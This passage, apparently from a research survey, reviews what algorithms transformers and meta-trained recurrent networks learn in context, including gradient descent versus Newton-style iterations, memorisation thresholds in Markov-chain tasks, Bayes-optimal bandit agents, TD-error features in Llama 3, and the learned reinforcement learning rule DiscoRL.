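Preconditioned gradient descent can also converge quickly. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues analyzed which weights are best for linear attention. According to Giannou and colleagues' summary, the best single layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The best two-layer solution is gradient descent with an adaptive step size, but the proof covers only a restricted set of weights.

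Fu and colleagues reply that no fixed preconditioner could have helped in their ill-conditioned test, because the steep directions differed in every prompt. They add that preconditioned gradient descent still reduces the error by a constant factor per step, while the transformer's middle layers converged faster. Both objections assume a fixed preconditioner, but GD++, the method von Oswald and colleagues found in linear transformers, computes its correction from the prompt and updates it at every layer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's iteration, and count it as support for their own view.

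Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, read this rule directly from trained weights. Their linear-attention transformers filled in a hidden block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. One attention head per layer was enough, and its weights reduced to three numbers. The resulting two-line algorithm reproduced the activations of every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. It is simple enough for a person to follow, but it only replaces networks without softmax or MLPs.

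The algorithm is GD++, but Lutz and colleagues argue that it is closer to Newton–Schulz. With suitable constants, and with the inputs A rescaled after each layer, it changes them by

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A

This is a standard form of the Newton–Schulz iteration. It keeps the strongest input direction at a strength of 1 and raises the weaker ones toward 1. A direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33 over the first three layers and reaches 0.998 after eight. Once all directions are equally strong, a single gradient step can solve the problem.

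Lutz and colleagues also object to calling this gradient descent because the transformer transforms data and has no explicit parameter to optimize. Yet they give an equivalent version of the algorithm with an explicit weight matrix W, where B holds the transformed targets:

W ← W − c(WA − B)Aᵀ

This is a gradient step on the squared error for the current, transformed data. Both descriptions therefore fit the same trained weights, and no experiment could distinguish them. Experiments can still measure how fast the layers converge and whether the preconditioning adapts to each prompt.

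A closed-form solution would differ from gradient descent because it skips the sequence of improving weights. For one input variable, it is a single division (10/5 = 2). Linear attention can only approach this result in steps, but standard transformers also contain layer normalization, which divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If a few entries are much larger than the rest, this roughly divides the smaller ones by the size of the large ones.

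*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a transformer with linear attention and layer normalization, trained on simple regression, mainly learns this closed-form calculation instead of gradient steps. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), traces the idea to Akyürek and colleagues, who used layer normalization to divide in one of their constructions. Giannou and colleagues also found that layer normalization significantly affects how well trained transformers perform. Theorists often leave out layer normalization to simplify the algebra, but this may change which algorithm the network learns.

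### Tests on unfamiliar data

Gradient descent starting from zero, Newton's iteration and least squares all multiply Xᵀy by a matrix that depends only on the inputs, so doubling every target exactly doubles their predictions. Changing the targets therefore tests all three at once.

Standard transformers do badly on such tests. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 examples and five unknown weights. The transformer's predictions deteriorated on unfamiliar targets much more than those of gradient descent. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar collapse on a nonlinear regression task, for rescaled targets and for inputs from a wider range than in training.

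Tests with rescaled inputs are harder to interpret. When Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs, their transformer's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, and when they cut the inputs to a third of their original size, it rose to 0.30. Rescaling would not have affected exact least squares. But gradient descent with a fixed learning rate also fails when inputs become too large, as does Newton's iteration from a fixed M(0), so the result is evidence only against an exact solution.

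Hill, Eyre and Creager (*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, 2025) changed the directions of the inputs instead of their size. They trained transformers on 20-dimensional problems whose inputs lay in the same 10-dimensional subspace, and tested them on inputs from the full space. The transformers failed on these new inputs, although least squares handled them. The reverse is much easier. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on the full space and tested it on prompts confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, where its error was 0.0014 after 20 examples.

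Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these transformers generalize. This is true of the textbook versions, but a network could run perfect gradient descent within the training subspace and still fail outside it, because training never adjusts the weights that would process the other ten directions. The experiment shows that the learned procedure is not general, but leaves open what it does on inputs within the training subspace.

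Even there, the match with known algorithms is only approximate. Hill and colleagues found that with many familiar examples, the transformers' error remained orders of magnitude above that of least squares. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the error levels off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. They attribute part of this error to the difficulty of training transformers to multiply precisely. A network could therefore follow the steps of a known algorithm and still be inaccurate because it carries out each step imprecisely.

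Different training runs may also produce different algorithms. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes attacks that alter a prompt to push a transformer's prediction toward a chosen value. If two networks run the same algorithm, an attack on one should usually work on the other. Attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers trained from different random seeds, but less well between larger networks. They also transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, according to a summary in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026). Poor transfer suggests that the algorithms differ, though attacks may exploit small imperfections that vary even between networks with the same basic algorithm.

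Results for linear attention do not necessarily carry over to softmax attention. Most regression experiments use independent examples, but neighbouring parts of real text are related. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of network using prompts whose inputs were correlated, most strongly between neighbours. When the query was also correlated with the examples before it, the error fell modestly with linear attention and much more with softmax. They suggest that softmax can give more weight to the most informative examples for each query, an effect that the theory of linear attention does not capture.

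### Changing the intermediate layers

A causal intervention could distinguish between algorithms that reach the same answer. Suppose a network has reached a weight of 1.5 in the example, and a researcher changes its internal estimate to 1.2. One gradient step would halve the remaining error from 0.8 to 0.4, giving a weight of 1.6. If the network instead stores M, the same change lowers M from 0.15 to 0.12, and one Newton iteration would give a weight of 1.68.

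Replacing the targets halfway through the network should have a larger effect. In Fu and colleagues' construction, the first layers work only on the inverse, so the final prediction would fit the new targets as if they had been there from the start. A network running gradient descent would by then have built part of its prediction from the old targets.

Such experiments are straightforward in linear transformers because researchers know what each part of the activations represents. In standard transformers, they first have to find the estimate and learn how to edit it. Akyürek and colleagues' nonlinear probes worked better than their linear ones, which suggests that the network does not store its estimate along simple directions that a researcher could shift.

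## When does a network learn a general method instead of memorising its training tasks?

Most of the regression transformers described so far saw a new task in every training prompt. If the training tasks instead come from a limited list, a network can also predict well by storing the list in its weights and using the examples in the prompt only to recognise the task. This works better than a general method on the training tasks, because picking a task from a list takes less evidence than estimating it from scratch, but it can fail badly on tasks outside the list.

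Researchers usually call this second strategy memorising, although the network stores tasks, not individual prompts, and can handle prompts it has never seen. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, therefore consider the label misleading and call the strategy specialised.

### How many training tasks does it take?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on eight-dimensional regression with up to 16 noisy examples per prompt. The true weights for each prompt came from a fixed list of M random tasks. For new tasks, the best possible estimator is ridge regression. For tasks on the list, it is a weighted average of the stored weights:

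ŵ = Σₜ pₜ wₜ, with pₜ proportional to exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₜ·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25. Suppose the list contains only the weights 1 and −1, and the prompt contains the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit y = 2x. The squared errors total 5 for the weight 1 and 45 for the weight −1, so the average is almost exactly 1. For a query of 3, the memorising estimator predicts 3 and ridge regression predicts 5.71, while the right answer is 6. If the list had included the weight 2, the memorising estimator would have predicted 6.

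With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of the memorising estimator. With more tasks, the transformer moved toward ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising estimator. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training prompts while keeping the same tasks. With about a thousand to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra prompts moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks or more, the extra prompts moved them closer, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. For a smaller, four-layer transformer, this change in direction occurred between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

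The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of input dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, as expected if a larger network can store more tasks.

### Four strategies for the same sequence

These comparisons involve only outputs. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the circuits behind each strategy. They used the Markov chain prediction task from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. With ten states, a table of 100 transition probabilities describes a chain completely. Gibson and colleagues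 drew K random tables before training, and every training sequence came from one of them. A two-layer transformer had to predict the next state at each point in sequences of up to 256 states.

The network can memorise the K chains or use a general method. In either case, it can rely on how often single states occur or on which states follow which. That gives four strategies:

| Strategy | How it predicts | Circuit in the trained transformer |
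|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Counts how often each state has occurred so far | The first attention layer averages over all positions, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction |
| 2-Gen | Counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | Induction head |
| 1-Mem | Identifies the stored chain from the frequencies of single states | The same average as in 1-Gen, which both MLPs combine with the current state to retrieve stored probabilities |
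| 2-Mem | Identifies the stored chain from pairs of neighbouring states | Encoder, pool and decoder |

To tell the strategies apart, Gibson and colleagues wrote down a Bayesian predictor for each. The two general ones add 1 to every count, which keeps the estimates reasonable in short sequences:

1-Gen: P(next state is b) = (count of b + 1) / (length so far + 10)

2-Gen: P(next state is b) = (times b followed the current state + 1) / (times the current state occurred + 10)

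Suppose a sequence has 190 states so far and state 7 accounts for 29 of them. 1-Gen gives state 7 a probability of 30/200 = 0.15. If the current state has occurred 20 times before, and state 7 came next 14 of those times, 2-Gen gives it 15/30 = 0.5. The memorising predictors instead average the stored chains' transition probabilities, weighting each chain by how probable it makes the sequence.

2-Mem has the lowest possible loss on the training chains. With 128 chains, it performs close to its best after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 states to perform comparably. Training sequences are much shorter than 10,000 states, so a network that uses 2-Gen can still lower its training loss by memorising.

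Gibson and colleagues compared the transformer's predictions with those of the four predictors throughout training, on both training chains and new ones. At nearly every K, the transformer first behaved like 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With more, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen. At intermediate values of K, it later drifted from 2-Gen to 2-Mem and lost the ability to predict new chains. The attention patterns changed at the same points as the predictions.

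### Tracing the circuits one connection at a time

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the network can be drawn as a graph in which every component receives a separate vector from each earlier one. Gibson and colleagues recorded these vectors on 512 sequences. They removed one connection at a time by replacing its vector with the average over those sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections with large effects, removed all the others at once, and adjusted the result by adding or deleting single connections. The final circuits preserved much, but not all, of the full network's performance.

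The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical version of the induction head from the first section. It estimates the transition probabilities by averaging the states that followed all earlier occurrences of the current state. In the trained network, the information for finding those occurrences mostly passed through the first MLP, although an induction head doesn't need an MLP.

Like an induction head, the 2-Mem circuit begins by looking at the previous state, but its second attention layer doesn't search for matches. The first attention layer and first MLP encode each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP decodes the average together with the current state:

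φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The average φ is a task vector, a compact summary of which chain produced the sequence. The encoding λ has to be nonlinear, because if it were a vector for the first state plus a vector for the second, the average would contain only the frequencies of single states. It could not distinguish the repeating patterns 3 7 3 7 and 3 3 7 7, which contain the same states equally often but in different pairs.

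Gibson and colleagues tested this account by patching φ from a sequence generated by chain B into the network while it processed a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted the next state according to B's transition probabilities. They replaced the whole output of the attention layer, which avoids the problem described earlier with patching a single direction. Linear probes suggest that φ mainly represents how likely each stored chain is, not the transition counts. The patching result is causal evidence for a kind of task summary that researchers had already found in language models, but without a complete circuit to explain how a model builds and uses it.

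### Two thresholds with different causes

The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, results from a race between a memorising circuit and an induction head. Memorising more chains takes longer, while the induction head takes about the same time to form at any K above the threshold. Near 94 chains, the outcome depends on the random seed. Some networks developed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 training steps.

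The race can have a sharp outcome because the circuits share the job of predicting. In a simplified picture, the network's prediction is

ϑ · (prediction of circuit A) + (1 − ϑ) · (prediction of circuit B)

If A gives the correct next state a higher probability than B does, training raises ϑ. A higher ϑ weakens the training signal to B, so a small early lead for A can keep B from developing, even if B would eventually have been better.

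Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-state attention without changing what the network computes on any input, and the threshold roughly doubled. A limit on what the network can store wouldn't explain this, because the architecture was unchanged. In the second, they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

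They also worked out why the induction head appears so suddenly. In a simplified attention-only transformer, it depended almost entirely on how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second layer attends to matches. Each is of little use without the other, but random Markov chains have weak regularities that slightly favor increasing each one even when both are near zero. For example, the state just before the current one is a little more likely than usual to come next. These small effects build up over a long plateau until each layer makes the other more useful, and then the loss drops quickly. When the researchers removed this regularity from the data, the first layer's attention grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their equations predicted.

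The upper threshold, K₂, is an estimated storage limit of about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first and the network memorises later. The delay grows rapidly with K, and Gibson and colleagues fit it with a curve proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)². According to this formula, the delay is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000 as with 1,000. Above K₂, the network should never memorise.

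A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, puts the limit at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, and the researchers acknowledge that the limit is hard to detect directly because the training loss keeps slowly falling. To find the cause of the limit, they built a minimal version of the memorising circuit. Removing one hidden layer from this circuit's decoder cut its limit by a factor of ten, while adding one to its encoder made almost no difference. Retrieving the right transition probabilities therefore seems to be harder than recognising the chain.

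### Why a general method can appear and then vanish

Park and colleagues credit Singh and colleagues with discovering in 2023 that in-context learning can be transient. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the same pattern in a classification task: accuracy on prompts that require in-context learning rises early in training, then slowly declines. The basic explanation is that training rewards performance on the training tasks, and memorising eventually performs better on them. This doesn't explain why the general method comes first or how long it lasts.

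Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a general one, and model the odds between them as

log(weight on memorising / weight on general method) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps. Compared with the general predictor, the memorising predictor has a loss that is lower by ΔL on the training tasks and a complexity that is higher by ΔC. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, which for the memorising predictor includes the whole list of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and favours the general method. The loss term grows with N and eventually overtakes it, favouring memorisation.

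Setting the two terms equal gives the time at which the network switches:

N\* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling ΔC/ΔL makes the switch take four times as long. A longer list of tasks raises ΔC, so the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks. With only three fitted parameters (α, γ and a power that adjusts the complexity estimates), the model predicted transformers' outputs very well in three kinds of task, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression. The model doesn't use the network's weights, so it explains when each strategy dominates but not how the network carries it out. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed size of a program may be a poor measure of how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

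Cagnetta and Christensen use the amount of data each solution requires to derive the order in which a network learns them. Each training document has T words drawn from one of D topics, and each topic is a set of probabilities over a vocabulary of V words. The general solution, like 1-Gen, counts how often each word appears in the prompt and adds one to each count. The data needed to learn this rule doesn't depend on D, whereas memorising the topics takes about DV/T documents. With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, memorising takes about 128 documents, and with ten times as many topics it takes about 1,280. The predictions have no fitted parameters, and one-layer transformers followed them.

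Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the order doesn't depend on circuits at all. They studied kernel regression, which combines fixed features and cannot develop new ones, on the task from Raventós and colleagues. It also generalizes first and memorises later. As it gets more data, it learns more and more complicated parts of the memorising solution. The part that lets it generalize is proportional to

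Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

This expression equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent from zero. On this account, a network that generalizes has not yet finished learning to memorise its training tasks.

Their theory also implies that the number of training tasks matters only indirectly. The parts of the solution that memorise depend on how the set of tasks differs from a normal distribution, and larger random sets usually differ less. To test this, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that had the same mean and spread but differed in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers generalised and then memorised. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorisation, and removing it kept the transformers generalising until training ended.

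This is good evidence that the number of tasks is too crude a measure of diversity. It doesn't refute the idea of a race between circuits, since changing one circuit's speed moved the lower threshold in the Markov-chain experiments. The sequence of events can occur without such a race in kernel regression, but that doesn't show that it occurs without one in transformers.

Researchers still disagree about whether the general method can last indefinitely. Raventós and colleagues extended training of their small transformer to two million steps, and above the threshold it kept moving closer to ridge regression. They concluded that undertraining was not the whole explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorising even with many tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen consider the switch to memorising inevitable as data grows, unless something limits the network's parameters or its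 training. The upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues propose would be such a limit. Because experiments have to stop at some point, researchers can't easily tell a network that will never memorise from one that will do so much later.

### One network, several algorithms

Between these phases, a network's behavior can reflect several strategies at once. Park and colleagues fitted transformers' predictions with a weighted average of four algorithms, essentially the same as the four in the table, and the fit was nearly perfect. They estimated the weights using only training chains, yet the mixture also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. In one run, the mixture changed considerably and performance on new chains changed abruptly, but the training loss fell smoothly and didn't reveal the switch. The good fit doesn't prove that the network runs four separate procedures,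 but the researchers could reconstruct stored transition tables from its MLP neurons in the memorising phases and not when it used 2-Gen.

The mixture also depends on the network's size. When Park and colleagues made their transformer four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before 2-Gen appeared. They suggest that the wider network memorises faster, which would fit the race between circuits.

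Finding a circuit doesn't always show which algorithm it runs. The encoder-pool-decoder circuit can also generalise, as Gibson and colleagues found with their minimal version. If the task vector can hold all 100 transition probabilities and there are enough training chains, the decoder can read the probabilities from the vector instead of retrieving a stored table. With few chains, the same architecture memorises even when the vector is large enough. Researchers therefore need to test a circuit on tasks outside the training list, and repeat the test if training continues.

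A network can even use different algorithms for successive tokens of one answer. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on several interleaved number sequences, each with its own label. When a label reappeared, the transformer had to resume the matching sequence. It used the label to predict the first value, but for the second it relied mostly on the value it had just seen. Daniels and colleagues traced the connections needed for each prediction and found two completely distinct circuits. The transformers also learned to continue a sequence much earlier in training than they learned to restart one. The team found a similar gap between the first and second tokens of translations in training checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model.

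## What do networks meta-trained for reinforcement learning compute?

The regression and sequence networks learned from examples that included the right answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent sees only the reward for the action it took, not what the other actions would have earned. A learned algorithm for this setting has to choose which actions to try as well as learn from their outcomes.

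### Learning from rewards with fixed weights

The simplest problem of this kind is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained an LSTM with 48 units on 20,000 episodes, each with a new bandit and 100 pulls. Before each pull, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward, and the pull number. Its activations carried over from one pull to the next but were reset at the start of each episode. The outer loop was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the weights to increase the total reward.

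Each episode presents a new bandit, so a fixed preference for one arm doesn't help. The outer loop can therefore raise the total reward only by making the network's choices depend on earlier rewards, which can only be stored in its activations during an episode. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective doesn't directly reward exploration, but the network learns to explore because doing so early leads to higher rewards later.

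Wang and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested the network on new bandits. On average, the networks from the best five of 100 training runs lost less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-written methods, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal strategy here. Without the reward input, performance fell to chance.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently used a similar design with a GRU. They also let its activations persist across several episodes in the same environment. In a maze, for example, the network could search for a target in the first episode and go straight to it in the next.

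### What a bandit player has to remember

To play a two-armed bandit optimally, an agent needs only four numbers, the successes and failures of each arm. If all payoff probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance that an arm will pay is

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

Suppose arm A has given a reward on 3 of 4 pulls and arm B on its only pull. Both have an estimated reward probability of 2/3, so an agent that stored only the estimates could not choose between them. But B is the better choice, because another pull would reveal more about it. With two pulls left, the expected total reward is 1.365 if the agent starts with A and 1.389 if it starts with B.

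The best choice also depends on the family of tasks. Wang and colleagues trained other networks on bandits whose two probabilities add up to 1, so a failure of A is evidence for B. With the same history, the estimates are now 4/7 for A and 3/7 for B, and A is the better choice. Networks trained on these linked arms played them about as well as the Gittins index but did worse on independent arms. Networks trained on independent arms did worse on linked ones. As in the regression experiments, the outer loop had produced an algorithm suited to its training tasks.

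The learned algorithm can also give up immediate reward to gain information. In a task with 11 arms and five pulls, one arm paid 5 and nine paid 1. The last arm paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which arm paid 5. The network learned to pull this arm first. That strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until one pays 5.

When the payoff probabilities changed during an episode, the network adjusted how quickly it learned. Wang and colleagues fitted its choices with a simple rule that updates an arm's estimated value v after each reward r:

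v ← v + α(r − v)

The best-fitting α was higher in episodes where the probabilities changed quickly, which makes sense because old rewards go out of date sooner. The weights were the same in every episode, so this adjustment happened in the activations, much as the GRU optimizers changed their effective learning rates. The rule did not fit the network's choices exactly, so the network was probably using a slightly different one.

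Behavior can also suggest a more sophisticated algorithm than the network needs. In a two-step task from neuroscience, each first action usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and one state gives a reward much more often. When a reward follows an unusual transition, an agent that repeats successful actions chooses the same first action again, while a planning agent switches to the action that more often leads to the rewarded state. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning. But Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other explanations. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the weights could simply store which first action to take after a reward in each state.

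### Do the internal states match the optimal ones?

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, looked for the counts inside such networks. A Bayes-optimal agent earns the highest possible average reward, or makes the best possible predictions, across the training distribution. The researchers chose 14 kinds of task for which the optimal agent is known: ten prediction tasks, such as predicting tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and four two-armed bandits. They trained ten LSTMs on each kind of task, using episodes of 20 steps.

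The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, even when episodes lasted 30 steps. Training runs differed at first but ended up with nearly the same behavior. To compare internal states as well as outputs, Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test from theoretical computer science. Both the network and the optimal agent update an internal state after each observation and use it to produce an output. Under this test, one system simulates another if a fixed translation between their states preserves both the outputs and the way the states change.

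They trained an MLP to do the translation and measured two errors. The state error is the distance between the translated state and the state the other machine reaches on the same inputs. The output error is the difference between the outputs before and after translation. Before translating, they reduced the network's state, which has 64 numbers in prediction tasks and 512 in bandits, to its two to four main directions of variation, matching the number of quantities the optimal agent tracks.

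Translation from the network to the optimal agent worked well, with small errors of both kinds. In the other direction, the output error was sometimes substantial. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need, which training doesn't penalize as long as the outputs are right. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the optimal agent in the same state, but they may put the network in two different states, and a translation from the agent's single state can't produce both.

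The successful direction is weaker evidence than it seems. It requires that the MLP can recover the counts from the network's state and that the network's outputs are nearly optimal. The behavioral comparison had already shown that the outputs were nearly optimal, and recovering the counts may not require the network to have learned anything. In the bandit tasks, the state error was already low for untrained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random recurrent network reaches a different state for almost every history, so its state preserves the whole history.

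The reverse translation is closer to a causal intervention, because it puts a state computed from the counts into the network and checks the resulting output. The match was less reliable in this test, but the intervention was rather crude. It set every direction outside the main two to four to its average value. The main directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in trained networks, and losing the rest could have caused some of the error. The evidence for optimal behavior is therefore stronger than the evidence that the network keeps and updates counts.

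*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) aims to make the agent's internal states clearer by changing the training. It trains one part of the agent to predict future observations and a separate part to choose actions from the resulting summary, which the reward objective cannot alter. The paper reports better representations with this design, but because the agent was built to have them, they are not evidence of what reward training produces by itself.

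Training doesn't always reach the optimum, either. With 5 to 50 arms and 10 pulls, the networks that Duan and colleagues trained earned at least as much as an approximate Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, they earned 438.9 on average, while the index earned 463.7. The same architecture matched the index when it was trained to imitate it, so the network could represent a better algorithm than its outer loop had found.

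Optimal behavior also depends on the training objective. Maximizing average reward produces agents that are indifferent to risk and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modifies meta-training to produce agents that respond to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

### Temporal-difference errors in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a reinforcement learning algorithm in Llama 3 70B, which had learned to predict text. They focused on the temporal-difference (TD) error. Let Q(s, a) be an agent's estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. If the action earns reward r and leads to state s′, then

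δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here δ is the TD error. Suppose Q for going left is 0, and going left gives no reward but leads to a state whose best action has a Q of 10. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is 9, and with α = 0.5, Q for going left rises to 4.5. The agent has learned, without receiving a reward, that going left is good. A myopic learner, with γ = 0, would have an error of 0 and learn nothing from this step.

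Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find TD errors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to turn an activation vector into a set of features and then reconstruct the vector from them. A penalty on the features' total activity keeps most of them at or near zero on any given input. Each feature is meant to represent one quantity, whereas single entries of Llama's 8,192-number vectors often mix several. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks in each of three tasks.

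In the first task, Llama made two left-or-right choices per episode and received a reward only after the second. The prompt contained the results of earlier episodes, the first seven of which used random choices. Llama often found the best policy within 30 episodes, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A model that learns from TD errors predicted Llama's choices better than a myopic one.

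In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of a separate agent learning to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid. It predicted the same moves less accurately when the prompt listed random rewards, so it was using the rewards and not just copying patterns of movement.

The third task had no rewards. Llama predicted the next step of a random walk among 15 nodes, which formed three tightly connected groups. An agent can still use TD errors here to learn the successor representation, which is how often it will soon visit each node from its current position.

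| Task | Correlation between features and TD errors | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 0.58 for the best feature | Switch off that feature | Lower rewards, and choices less like those of a TD learner |
| Grid | At least 0.75 for the four features tested | Switch off all four | Less accurate predictions of the agent's moves |
| Random walk | 0.60 for the best feature | Switch off that feature | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

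The original accuracy of 24.3% was close to the maximum, because each node has about four neighbours and the walk chooses among them at random.

The random walk also tested the rival explanation that Llama simply counts how often one node follows another. Features correlated much less with the surprise calculated from such counts (at most 0.18) than with TD errors. In the two-choice task, though, the best feature's correlation of 0.58 means that it accounts for only about a third of the variation in TD errors (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Chance probably contributed to this correlation, since the feature was the best match among the features of 80 autoencoders.

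The interventions show that these features matter for the tasks. As a control in the first two tasks, Demircan and colleagues switched off the features least correlated with TD errors, and this had little effect. But those features may hardly be active, so a stricter control would have been to switch off features that are as active as the TD-correlated ones but unrelated to TD errors.

Setting the TD feature to a strongly negative value in the first task weakened the later features that resembled Q-values and TD errors. This is consistent with a TD update, but damage to almost any useful feature could have a similar effect. A more specific experiment would raise the feature by a known amount after one action and check whether Llama then chooses that action more often, as the TD update αδ predicts. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the circuit that computes the errors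 or updates the values, and that Llama matches a TD learner imperfectly.

### Learned rules for training other agents

In all these cases, the learned algorithm is part of the agent that uses it. A meta-learned rule can also train other agents, much as a learned optimizer trains other models. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe the most successful published example, DiscoRL, in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper.

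Most reinforcement learning agents predict something that helps them learn, such as the value of an action. A human designer decides what these predictions mean and how they change the agent. In DiscoRL, training determines both. Each agent makes additional predictions with no assigned meaning. A separate meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss function for the agent's predictions and choices. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced an earlier rule of this kind, Learned Policy Gradient.

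The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first update rule is random too. Oh and colleagues used it to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and adjusted its weights to make the agents perform better. They trained one version on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments. The rules also worked in new environments, where they matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several benchmarks. They improved as the researchers added more training environments.

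Oh and colleagues found that the invented predictions contain information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards, and about the future entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how varied its choices will be. A full explanation would also have to show how the meta-network uses the predictions to change the agent. The weights of the larger version are public, so other researchers can investigate this.

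Goldie and colleagues describe how Chris Lu and colleagues (2022) rewrote a simpler learned rule by hand, turning the seven-input part of a training objective mentioned earlier into a short formula. The formula penalizes large changes to an agent's policy. Its inputs are based on two quantities, how much the probability of an action has changed and how much better than expected the action was. Because there are only two, the formula can be plotted as a surface, which makes it much easier to read than DiscoRL.

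Symbolic distillation automates this step, though only for rules with few inputs. Goldie and colleagues compared it with three other approaches: training a neural rule directly, distilling that rule into another neural network, and asking a language model to write new rules as code. They tested the approaches on several kinds of learned rule and judged interpretability subjectively.

| Way to obtain the rule | Environment data needed | Interpretability | Ability to scale |
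|---|---|---|---|
| Train a neural network directly | High | Bad | Best |
| Distill it into another network | No extra | Bad | Good |
| Distill it into a formula | No extra | Medium | Bad |
| Have a language model write code | Low | Good | Medium |

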